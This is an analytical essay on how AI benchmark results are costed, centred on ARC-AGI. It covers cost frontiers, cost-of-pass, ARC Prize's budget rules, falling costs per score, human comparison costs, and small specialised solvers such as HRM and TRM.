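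Splitting problems between two systems can also beat a third system that neither of them dominates. On HumanEval, sending a random 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost $1.93 and solve about 91% of them. One call to GPT-4 per problem costs the same and solves 89.6%. *AI Agents That Matter* and HAL therefore draw a frontier that allows such mixtures, and the single call to GPT-4 is not on it. The number of models on a frontier can thus depend on whether mixtures are allowed.

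A fixed budget reduces the comparison to accuracy alone. A wins with at most $0.20 per task, and B wins with at most $1. ARC Prize's contests on the platform Kaggle set the budget as hardware and time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that entrants in 2026 had four L4 graphics cards for 12 hours on ARC-AGI-2, and one RTX PRO 6000 card for nine hours on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports winning scores of 91.25% and 72.56%.

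Such a limit is easy to enforce, and price changes do not affect it. However, it also rewards skill at fitting a model onto the hardware, which is valuable engineering but a different ability from working out a new puzzle. Frieder's system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, uses a language model with 176 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, these would take up about 350 gigabytes, while the four L4 cards have 96 gigabytes between them. Frieder removed parts of the model, stored much of the rest at three bits per weight and retrained it to limit the damage.

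The cost per task calculated from a hardware budget depends on how many tasks are counted. An earlier version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page listed the Kaggle budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or $0.42 per task. Chollet and colleagues report a cost of $0.20 per task for the 2025 winner. Each contest run covers 240 puzzles, so a $50 run would come to $0.21 per puzzle, which probably explains the lower figure.

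A third option is a single ratio. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds:

**Cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / probability of a correct answer**

If a system succeeds 80% of the time and each attempt costs $0.50, a user needs 1.25 attempts on average, so a correct answer costs $0.625. For a system that never succeeds, the cost per correct answer is infinite. Erol and colleagues included a human expert as an option, with a cost based on pay and working time. They assigned each problem to the model or the expert, whichever cost less per correct answer. On problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, the average cost was $2.03 with o3-mini and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, although o3-mini is more expensive per token. They also found that majority voting and asking a model to revise its answer rarely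 justified the extra expense.

By this measure A is the best of the four systems, although it fails on four tasks out of five. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a ratio can favour a system that is cheap but not accurate enough to use. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a correct answer. If A always solves the same 20% of tasks and never solves the others, running it again does not help. Its cost-of-pass is $0.10 on the first group and infinite on the second, so the overall figure of $0.50 applies to neither group. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the ratio for each problem separately. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver gets only two attempts and no feedback on whether its answer is right, so the ratio is a useful summary but does not describe a strategy the solver could follow.

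### The frontier for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize published the cost of each of its twelve Astra runs on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Reasoning effort | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $49,791 | $23,457 | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | $38,166 | $21,298 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | $48,090 | $19,285 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | $40,705 | $18,817 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
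| Extra high | $37,317 | $18,147 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | $26,098 | $17,332 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort had the highest score and the lowest cost, so it dominates the other five. The run at medium effort, for example, cost almost $22,000 more and scored 24 points lower.

Every run with the Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than every Standard run, so no Standard run is on the combined frontier. The frontier consists of two adapter runs, the one at maximum effort, which was the cheapest, and the one at high effort, which had the highest score. The adapter run at extra-high effort, for instance, is not on the frontier because it cost $815 more than the run at maximum effort and scored 0.2 points lower.

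The second result on the frontier cost $1,485 more than the first and scored 1.3 points higher. With single runs, that difference in score may be luck. If it is, only the run at maximum effort belongs on the frontier.

More thinking can cost less in a game because the total cost is the number of turns multiplied by the average cost of a turn, and a model that thinks harder may need fewer turns. On a fixed puzzle, more thinking usually costs more, because the model answers and stops. For example, a careful player who spends $1 per turn and finishes a game in 200 turns pays $200, while a hasty player who spends $0.50 per turn and needs 600 turns pays $300. Extra turns are especially expensive for a language model because it has to process the earlier part of the game again each time.

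This probably explains why the cost with the Provider Adapter fell steadily as reasoning effort rose. The Standard results are less regular. The run at low effort had by far the lowest score and cost about $10,000 less than the one at medium effort. A run that gets stuck on early levels can cost less because it never reaches the later ones, especially if ARC Prize still stops runs that use too many actions on one level.

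For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. On the public games, 42% of attempts succeeded, so one completed game cost about $35. Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game on the 55 semi-private games. The two sets differ in difficulty, but the cost gap is too large for that to matter much.

ARC Prize also makes a comparison that is much less favourable to the AI. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the electricity for a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents. ARC Prize considers this closer to the right figure to compare with an AI's cost. But Astra's costs are based on retail prices, which have to cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit as well as electricity. A fair comparison would be between a tester's pay and the retail price, or between the energy used by the brain and by the computers.

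### Does the $10,000 limit still apply?

All twelve Astra runs cost more than ARC Prize's rules allow. In late November 2026, its testing policy still capped each semi-private evaluation at $10,000. In September, a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page also restricted the display to systems that cost less than $10,000. Astra's cheapest run exceeded the limit by $7,332 and its most expensive one by almost $40,000. ARC Prize has therefore not applied its written limit to at least one prominent model.

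This could distort comparisons. If ARC Prize makes exceptions only for the best-known models, other models may appear on the leaderboard only at the settings that fit the budget. Astra's results show that on ARC-AGI-3 these are not necessarily the settings with the lowest reasoning effort.

Outside developers may spend at most the same amount on running a system they submit for verification, and ARC Prize refunds up to $2,500 of it. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that the difference between the spending limit and the refund encourages developers to make their systems cheaper to run.

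### What a cost per task leaves out

A cost per task covers only part of E, the term in Schwartz and colleagues' formula for the cost of running the finished system. It leaves out training data and failed runs. ARC Prize does not limit how much developers spend on training a model before they submit it.

Leaving out the cost of preparation can make a specialised solver look very cheap. Suppose a team spends $24,000 generating synthetic puzzles and training a solver, which then runs on 240 hidden puzzles for $0.20 each. Including the preparation raises the cost to about $100 per puzzle. Charging all of a general model's training to one benchmark would make little sense, because the training also serves millions of other uses. But a solver that only does ARC puzzles has no other uses to share the expense.

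Some developers include training in the cost they report. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Mithil Vakde, describes a small network that starts from random weights and trains for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network learns from the public training puzzles and from the examples in the evaluation puzzles, and solves 44% of the public evaluation set. The 67 cents covers this training but not the earlier versions that Vakde built and improved on.

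Preparation can also pay for itself if people use the system often enough. *AI Agents That Matter* describes a question-answering system based on GPT-3.5 for which finding a better prompt cost about $2.70. The new prompt reduced the cost of 100 questions from $0.38 to $0.17, and the savings covered the initial cost after about 1,350 questions. A benchmark with 120 puzzles would not reach that point, so a report should give one-off and running costs separately.

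The cost of failed attempts is harder to trace. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. If every entry had used a full $50 of computation, the total would have been about $758,000. The true figure is probably lower, because some entries will have crashed or finished early, but it is still far more than the $50 or so for the winning run. This estimate also excludes computation on the teams' own computers and the time they spent writing code.

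ARC Prize calculates cost from public retail rates. Outsiders can check these rates, but a provider may set them below its own costs to attract customers, or far above them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reported that Astra launched at the same price as Claude Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The two models could still differ in cost to their providers and customers, since one may need many more tokens for the same task.

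The cost of running a model on a benchmark may differ from its cost in ordinary use. NovelQA tests models on questions about novels and asks all the questions about a book at once, so a model that processes the whole book does so only once. A chatbot user would ask one question at a time and pay for the whole book each time. *AI Agents That Matter* compares this approach with looking up only the relevant passages, which costs half as much on the benchmark but less than a twentieth as much in ordinary use.

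### The minimum a cost report should state

A reader should be able to recalculate the figure at different prices and see what it covers. That requires at least the following:

- The exact model, reasoning effort, harness, test set and date. In one comparison in *Every Eval Ever*, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in two different harnesses, but one run cost $111 and the other $166.
- The number of input and output tokens, with any discounts for repeated text. At Astra's list prices, $17,332 could pay for 1.7 billion input tokens, 350 million output tokens or any mixture in between. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of privacy in systems with several users, comes with a record of every call, so that others can recalculate its costs later.
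- The prices and the date on which they applied, or, for a system on the developer's own machines, the type and number of chips and the hours of use.
- The number of tasks, attempts and correct answers, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* would use to report the cost per attempt and per verified success.
- The elapsed time, and whether tasks ran one after another or in parallel.
- The number of complete runs and how much their scores and costs varied.
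- The costs outside the model's bill, including tools, grading and any training specifically for the benchmark. *InferenceBench* (2026), which asks agents to speed up language models, lists graphics-card time separately, at $47.76 for a full set of 12 two-hour runs.

ARC Prize already provides much of this. For the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, it publishes the models' outputs along with the time, cost and score. Its announcement of the Astra results gives the setup, reasoning effort and cost of each run. However, the announcement compares token use only in aggregate and includes just one run at each setting.

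## What have the published costs shown?

ARC Prize began requiring every reported result to include its cost in December 2024, when the results of OpenAI's o3 showed how much a score could depend on spending. Since then, the cost of reaching a given score on the grid puzzles has fallen very fast. But testing the newest models on interactive games now costs tens of thousands of dollars per run.

### One result at three prices

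ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at two settings that OpenAI chose. The run with 6 samples per puzzle used 33.5 million tokens in total, and the run with 1,024 samples used 5.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord calculated that the larger setting produced about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly as many as are in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*).

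OpenAI was not yet selling o3, so ARC Prize had to borrow a price from other models. ARC Prize first put the 6-sample run on the 400 public puzzles at $6,677, which works out at $60 per million tokens, and gave no cost for the larger setting. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) was among the reports of that revision. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80. Multiplying each price by the token counts gives these costs per semi-private puzzle:

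| Date of the estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 samples (75.7%) | 1,024 samples (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The computation was done before any of these estimates, and only the price list changed. All three sets of figures still circulate, so two articles can report costs for the same run that differ tenfold. ARC Prize's table also mixes them. It lists the 6-sample run on the public puzzles at the March price of $167 per puzzle, while a price of $80 per million tokens would give $22 per puzzle.

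The last few points were extremely expensive at any of the three prices. On the current figures, the 6-sample run cost about $35 per puzzle solved. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles and cost $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle.

### Why extra effort buys less and less

Most reasoning models now have several effort settings, and ARC Prize plots each setting's cost and score and joins the points with a line. The line usually rises steeply and then flattens. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranged from 33.0% at $0.35 per puzzle to 85.0% at $1.87. At the cheapest setting, each solved puzzle cost $1.06 on average. Each additional puzzle solved by moving to the most expensive setting cost about $2.90, which is higher but still far below o3's figure. Claude Opus 5's line had already flattened by the high effort setting. According to ARC Prize, going from high to maximum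 effort raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 88.3% to 90.4% and left its ARC-AGI-1 score at 97.5%.

A simple model of repeated attempts explains much of the flattening. Suppose a test has 100 puzzles and a system always recognises a correct answer. Each attempt at a puzzle has a 50% chance of success for 50 easy puzzles, 5% for 30 harder ones, and 0.1% for the remaining 20.

| Attempts per puzzle | Puzzles solved, on average | Gain over the previous row |
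|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | – |
| 10 | 62 | 36 |
| 100 | 82 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 11 |

The first few attempts solve the easy puzzles. After that, most of the money goes on puzzles that the system has already solved or is very unlikely to solve. Each row also costs ten times as much as the one above, so the gain per dollar falls much faster than the figures in the last column. A real system does worse because it can't reliably identify which of its answers is correct. Thinking for longer within one attempt has a similar problem, since a model that has found the rule may keep checking it while the customer pays for the extra computation.

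*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* fits a line through the costs and scores of different systems on ARC-AGI-1 and finds that a tenfold increase in cost goes with about 15 more points. It concludes that reaching 100% by scaling up would be "economically prohibitive". Individual models have had very different slopes from the one fitted across systems. o3 gained about 5 points per tenfold increase in cost between its two settings, while GPT-5.5 gained about 70 points per tenfold increase between the two ends of its ARC-AGI-2 curve. Scores above 95% came within a few months of the survey, through new models with better cost-score curves rather than larger budgets for old models.

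Someone choosing a model therefore has to compare scores and costs across all the effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) does this for three versions of GPT-5.6, using an index that combines several tests. For every effort setting of Terra, some setting of Sol or Luna either scores higher at no extra cost or scores the same for less. A buyer who looked at only one setting of each model could easily miss this.

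### The falling cost of a fixed score

The next table shows costs at five score levels over time. The o3 figures use the December 2025 price. The other ARC-AGI-1 costs come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, except Gemini 3 Pro's, from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

| Level | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 75% | December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26.80 |
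| | 2025 | Pang's program search | 77.1% | $3.97 |
| | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| | By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 87% | December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| | By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 30% | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
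| | By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 33.6% | $0.23 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 54% | December 2025 | Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% | about $30 |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| | By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 84% | By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |

At the 75% level on ARC-AGI-1, the cost fell about 160-fold in 14 months, a rate of nearly 80-fold a year. That rate depends heavily on the starting price, and would be about 60-fold a year with the December 2024 price for o3 or about 430-fold with the March 2025 price. At the 87% level, the rate was about 800-fold a year. On ARC-AGI-2, the cost of scoring at least 54% fell ninefold in about six months, and the cost of scoring about 85% fell sevenfold in a few months at most. Annual rates extrapolated from such short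 periods would be very large and mean little.

ARC Prize's results overview for June to November 2026 gives scores but not costs, so the table leaves out the latest models. The cost of high scores probably kept falling. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says the July model scored above 90% on both sets of puzzles at a negligible cost per task.

Scores have also risen at a fixed budget. In August 2025, The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2 to $4 per puzzle. In December, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. By the following April, a score of 85% cost $1.87 per puzzle.

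*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes most of the 390-fold drop in cost from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro to fewer parallel samples rather than better algorithms. Cutting o3 from 1,024 samples to 6 does reduce its cost 170-fold, which leaves a factor of only 2.3 to explain. But that cut also lowered o3's score by 12 points, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher than the 1,024-sample o3 run at less than half the cost of the 6-sample run. If GPT-5.2 Pro does need fewer samples for a better score, then the model has improved.

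Costs on other benchmarks have fallen more slowly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks. They then estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell among models on the price-performance frontier.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
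|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes 1, so those data are consistent with no decline. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates that vary widely. Researchers at Epoch AI put the annual fall in token prices, at constant performance, between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, and Erol and colleagues found about 25-fold on one mathematics test and 3-fold on another. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the total cost rather than the price per token. A reasoning model may have a lower price per token than an older model but use so many more tokens that an answer costs more.

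The ARC figures are so much higher for several reasons. They start with a demonstration that OpenAI never sold in that form, and they compare that expensive first success with the cheapest later one instead of fitting a trend to many models. Costs also tend to fall fastest just after models first reach a score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Developers may also have trained later models on ARC-style puzzles, which would lower the cost on this benchmark more than on other work. I therefore think the 5- to 10-fold range is a safer guide than the ARC rate to the future price of AI in general.

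### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues separate three causes of the decline. To remove competition, they look only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so that sellers have little room for a large markup. To remove hardware, they divide by the improvement in chips, which lowers the cost of the same computation by about 30% a year. They attribute what remains to algorithms, in a broad sense that includes better training data and more economical model designs. Their estimates imply the following annual factors, which multiply to give the total:

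| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Algorithms are the largest estimated factor on both benchmarks, at almost the same size. Competition seems to have mattered far more for AIME than for GPQA Diamond. The estimate for algorithms is rough, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond, and it describes only frontier models. Across all the open-weight models in the sample, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would predict. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of models behind the frontier were optimising for other things, such as speed.

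*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 3.2-fold figure half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress and divides the other half among three other measures. One of these comes from image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. The two rates are similar although they come from different fields and methods.

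Nobody can do the same calculation for ARC-AGI, because most of the systems on its cost frontier are closed. But hardware that gets 30% cheaper each year would lower costs only about 1.5-fold in 14 months, a small part of the 160-fold decline at the 75% level. Pang's program search is a fairly clear example of a better algorithm. It saves useful programs in a library as it works through the training puzzles, and reusing them cut calls to a language model from 36 to 10 per puzzle.

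Pricing decisions can also have a large effect on the cost of a result. *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, a newsletter article, notes that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, which made every result five times cheaper with no change to the model. By contrast, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, yet it matched Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2 for about a seventh of its cost.

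### The cheapest solvers

Small specialised solvers cost far less than any of these models. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 contest, at $0.20 per puzzle. Within a few months, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored higher at a similar cost (33.6% at $0.23 per puzzle), although it was tested on the semi-private puzzles and its training used far more computation.

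Vakde's small transformer scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set for 67 cents in total, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 puzzles. Vakde now objects to the per-puzzle figure because the network trains on the examples of all the puzzles at once. Somebody with a single puzzle could not get an answer for a 400th of the price. When Vakde trained the network on each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%. The design also does much worse on harder puzzles, scoring 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

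In August 2026 the company Pathway reported that BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters, scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort scored 34.2% at 11 times the cost, or less than one cent per puzzle.

The cheapest result uses no neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that looks for short rules that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It changes and recombines candidate rules in an evolutionary search guided by hand-written pattern detectors. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set (16 of 120 puzzles), using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per puzzle, or less than half a cent for the whole set. That assumes a very low rate of about 0.4 cents per processor-hour, but even at ten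 times that rate, AlexNot would be hundreds of times cheaper than NVARC.

The score is notable because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had tried to remove puzzles that search can solve, and the search program that won the 2020 contest scored only 1.6% on the semi-private set. Case and Danger compare AlexNot with the top three entries of 2025, but those entries were scored on private puzzles, while AlexNot was scored on public ones that anyone can study. The contest leaderboard is a better test, and there AlexNot and NVARC together scored 31.53%. NVARC's published score of 24% makes the gain look like more than seven points. However, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* measured an average of about 29% for the released NVARC model on the semi-private puzzles, which suggests a gain closer to two or three points, not much more than the typical difference between identical runs.

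A cheap solver is also of limited use to someone who needs more answers than it can give. On the contest's hardware, AlexNot ran through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes of the 12 hours available. Case and Danger used the remaining time to run NVARC. A user with no other solver would still have no answer for most of the puzzles.

### What people cost

In December 2024, ARC Prize said that it could pay a person about $5 to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. At its cheaper setting, o3 cost about $20 per puzzle at the price ARC Prize used then, and $27 at the price it adopted a year later. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* estimates the human cost at $0.30 to $0.60 by pricing one or two minutes of work at the median wage. The $5 figure is higher largely because test-takers have to be recruited and paid for a whole session, not just for the minutes they spend on the puzzle.

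The survey concludes that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much as people for comparable performance, but its own data include a counterexample. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 84.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.17 per puzzle, so it was cheaper than the wage estimate and more accurate than the average crowd worker. People take 2.7 to 5 minutes per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, which at the same wage would cost about $0.80 to $1.50. They solved 66% of the test inputs they tried, so a correct answer from a person would cost between $1.20 and $2.30, compared with $2.20 for GPT-5.5. By early 2026, the best models cost about as much as people on the grid puzzles.

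People still use far less energy than AI systems, though the gap is probably smaller than the survey suggests. It estimates that a person uses about 2,400 joules on a puzzle and that AI systems use a million to ten million times as much. Even the lower figure is about 670 kilowatt-hours per puzzle, which would cost over $130 at the electricity price that ARC Prize assumes. That might be plausible for o3's larger run, but hardly for a model that solves puzzles at 17 cents each.

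### The rising cost of testing

The cost of setting a new record has been rising, even as the cost of matching an old score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on their three benchmarks became between 3 and 18 times as expensive each year. Both trends can occur together. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall, so roughly half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

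Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort cost $3.76 per task on its index, 20% more than Claude Fable 5, because it produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Each task would have cost about $5.16 if Anthropic had not cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%.

Interactive games cost much more to evaluate because they take so many turns. Running GPT-5.5 at its best setting on the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would cost about $224. ARC Prize spent about $10,000 testing Claude Opus 4.8 on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it scored 1.5%. In one public game, the model passed three levels, then used about 490 actions on the fourth while switching back and forth between five contradictory theories. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% at maximum effort, and The Algorithmic Bridge put the cost of that evaluation at close to $20,000.

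ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost $358,503 in total. The most expensive run, at $49,791, cost more than all 21,730 attempts in the original study for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It also cost about as much as the human testing for ARC-AGI-3. The 2,893 human attempts would have cost about $37,000 at ARC Prize's average of $12.78 per attempt, and no more than about $51,000 even if every attempt had earned the $5 bonus.

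Such prices discourage repeat runs, the only way to find out how much a score varies by chance. Halving the uncertainty in an average takes four times as many runs. Four runs of Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness would cost about $104,000, and would halve the uncertainty of a single run for only that model at that setting. Outsiders with enough money can repeat tests on the public games, but they can't check an official semi-private score, because only ARC Prize can run the semi-private games.

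Gundlach and colleagues describe the same problem in other fields. Testing some models on SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars, and one group spent $5,000 testing how well GPT-4 handled long texts. Small academic groups struggle to pay for this, and private firms such as Artificial Analysis have taken over part of the work. These firms publish many useful results but do not make some of their data, including historical prices, easily available. Gundlach and colleagues had to reconstruct those prices from copies in the Internet Archive.

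## Do solvers built for one benchmark carry over to general models?

A solver built for one benchmark may work on other tasks, its ideas may be reused in general models, or the puzzles it was trained on may be good training for other kinds of reasoning. The evidence for these three possibilities is very uneven. Small networks built for ARC can't answer a new puzzle until somebody trains them on it, and little has been documented about how ideas pass from contest entries into commercial models. By 2026, much of the transfer was in the other direction, with contest entrants using general models and coding agents on the puzzles.

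### Two small networks that revise their answers

The best-known specialised solvers of 2025 were the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published the HRM in June 2025. It has only 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Sapient reported a score of 41% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. The design borrows an idea from neuroscience, combining a slow module for planning with a fast module for details. The two exchange results several times before the network produces a grid. The network then either stops or repeats the process.

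Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the TRM. On the puzzle whose rule is "cut out the largest shape", it would work like this:

1. The network holds the test grid, a draft answer, and a scratch area of numbers that do not stand for any grid.
2. It updates the scratch area six times, consulting the test grid and the draft each time.
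3. It uses the scratch area to revise the draft once.
4. It goes through steps 2 and 3 three times, which completes one round. The next round starts from the revised draft, and there are up to 16 rounds.

An early draft might show the green bar one cell too short, and a later round could correct it. The same small network runs 336 times over 16 rounds. During training, the program compares the draft with the right answer after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it receives.

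After training on 1,000 examples, the HRM solved 55.0% of a set of very hard Sudokus and the TRM solved 87.4%. Most of the gain came from training the TRM by backpropagating through a full cycle of updates, whereas the HRM backpropagates through only the last two of every six network calls. When the TRM was trained the HRM's way, it solved 56.5%.

In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained both designs on the same data. They added their own improved version and an ordinary network that does not loop. The ARC scores allow two attempts.

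| Network | Parameters | Hard Sudokus | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 18.3% | 8.0% | 33.5% | 1.7% |
| HRM | 27 million | 50.0% | 71.1% | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 87.4% | 80.0% | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| Improved version | 13.6 million | 98.4% | 84.7% | 59.5% | 11.7% |

Looping makes a very large difference on Sudokus and mazes but a much smaller one on ARC-AGI-1. Jolicoeur-Martineau's own figure for the TRM on ARC-AGI-2 was 8%, but on 120 puzzles the difference between 8% and 2.5% is only six or seven puzzles.

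### Where the HRM's score came from

The HRM attracted so much attention that ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles and then analysed what drove its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports verified scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score was down from 41% on the public set, a drop at the high end of normal. A network that had only memorised the public puzzles would probably have dropped to 10% or less.

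The hierarchy contributed little. When ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about five points of the original, even though nobody had tuned the transformer. Shakhvalieva and colleagues later compared separate and shared modules with equal numbers of parameters, and neither was consistently better across their tasks.

The number of rounds mattered far more. A second round added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score. Most of this benefit arises in training. A network trained with many rounds gave first drafts that were over 15 points better, even when it couldn't revise them. The TRM behaves similarly. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that a released version solved 38.25% of puzzles after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its last. Voting over 1,000 altered copies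 of each puzzle added more than the later steps did, raising the score from 29.25% to 40%.

Sapient trained the HRM on the examples from 960 puzzles: the 400 it would be tested on, 400 from the public training set and 160 from ConceptARC. The training data did not include the test answers. ARC Prize also retrained the HRM without the other 560 puzzles, and its score fell only from 41% to 31%. The HRM therefore gets most of its score from training on the examples of the puzzles it has to solve, so its method is a form of test-time training.

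### A new puzzle means more training

When the HRM or the TRM answers a test question, its input is the test grid and an ID for the puzzle, without the puzzle's examples. It must have learned in training which rule goes with that ID. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave the TRM blank or random IDs, its score fell from 40% to zero.

This follows from the design, because the ID is the network's only clue to the rule. A person who saw the largest-shape test grid without the two examples couldn't solve it either. The need to train on each new puzzle is a more serious limitation. A language model can attempt a new puzzle straight away, but these networks need somebody to assign the puzzle an ID and train them on its examples first. For this reason, ARC Prize's run of the HRM on 100 hidden puzzles took more than nine hours and cost $148.50. Sapient told ARC Prize that it had tried giving the network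 the examples as input instead of an ID. This worked well on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but IDs did much better on the small collection of real ARC puzzles.

The networks learn something from one puzzle that helps with another. ARC Prize guessed that an HRM trained on each puzzle alone would score about 21%, the level that CompressARC reaches that way. It did not have time to test this, but Vakde ran a similar experiment with a small transformer that also gives each puzzle its own learned label. The transformer lost more than half its score when trained on one puzzle at a time, so perhaps half of such a score comes from what the puzzles have in common. ARC Prize's description of this transfer as "limited" is a little harsh, because its experiment still let each puzzle benefit from 399 others.

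Trained networks do not transfer in this way between different kinds of task. Each column in the table above required a separately trained network, although the training recipe carries over from Sudokus to mazes. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also changed the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of random noise from task to task, and added an image-processing component for ARC.

Even within one task, these networks can fail just outside the range they were trained on. In an arithmetic test, the network is given some numbers and a result and must fill in the operations, as in 3 ? 4 ? 5 = 17, where the answer is to multiply and then add. The training problems had results from 0 to 101. On new problems in that range, the TRM got 98.8% right, but on problems with results from 102 to 201 it got 36.2%. The HRM fell from 92.0% to 13.8%.

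The improved network scored 96.3% in the familiar range and 71.2% outside it. A variant that differed only in which loops it learned from during training scored 99.6% and 17.9%. These were single runs, but a gap that large outside the familiar range is unlikely to be luck. Testing only on familiar problems would have favored the variant, even though it generalized worse.

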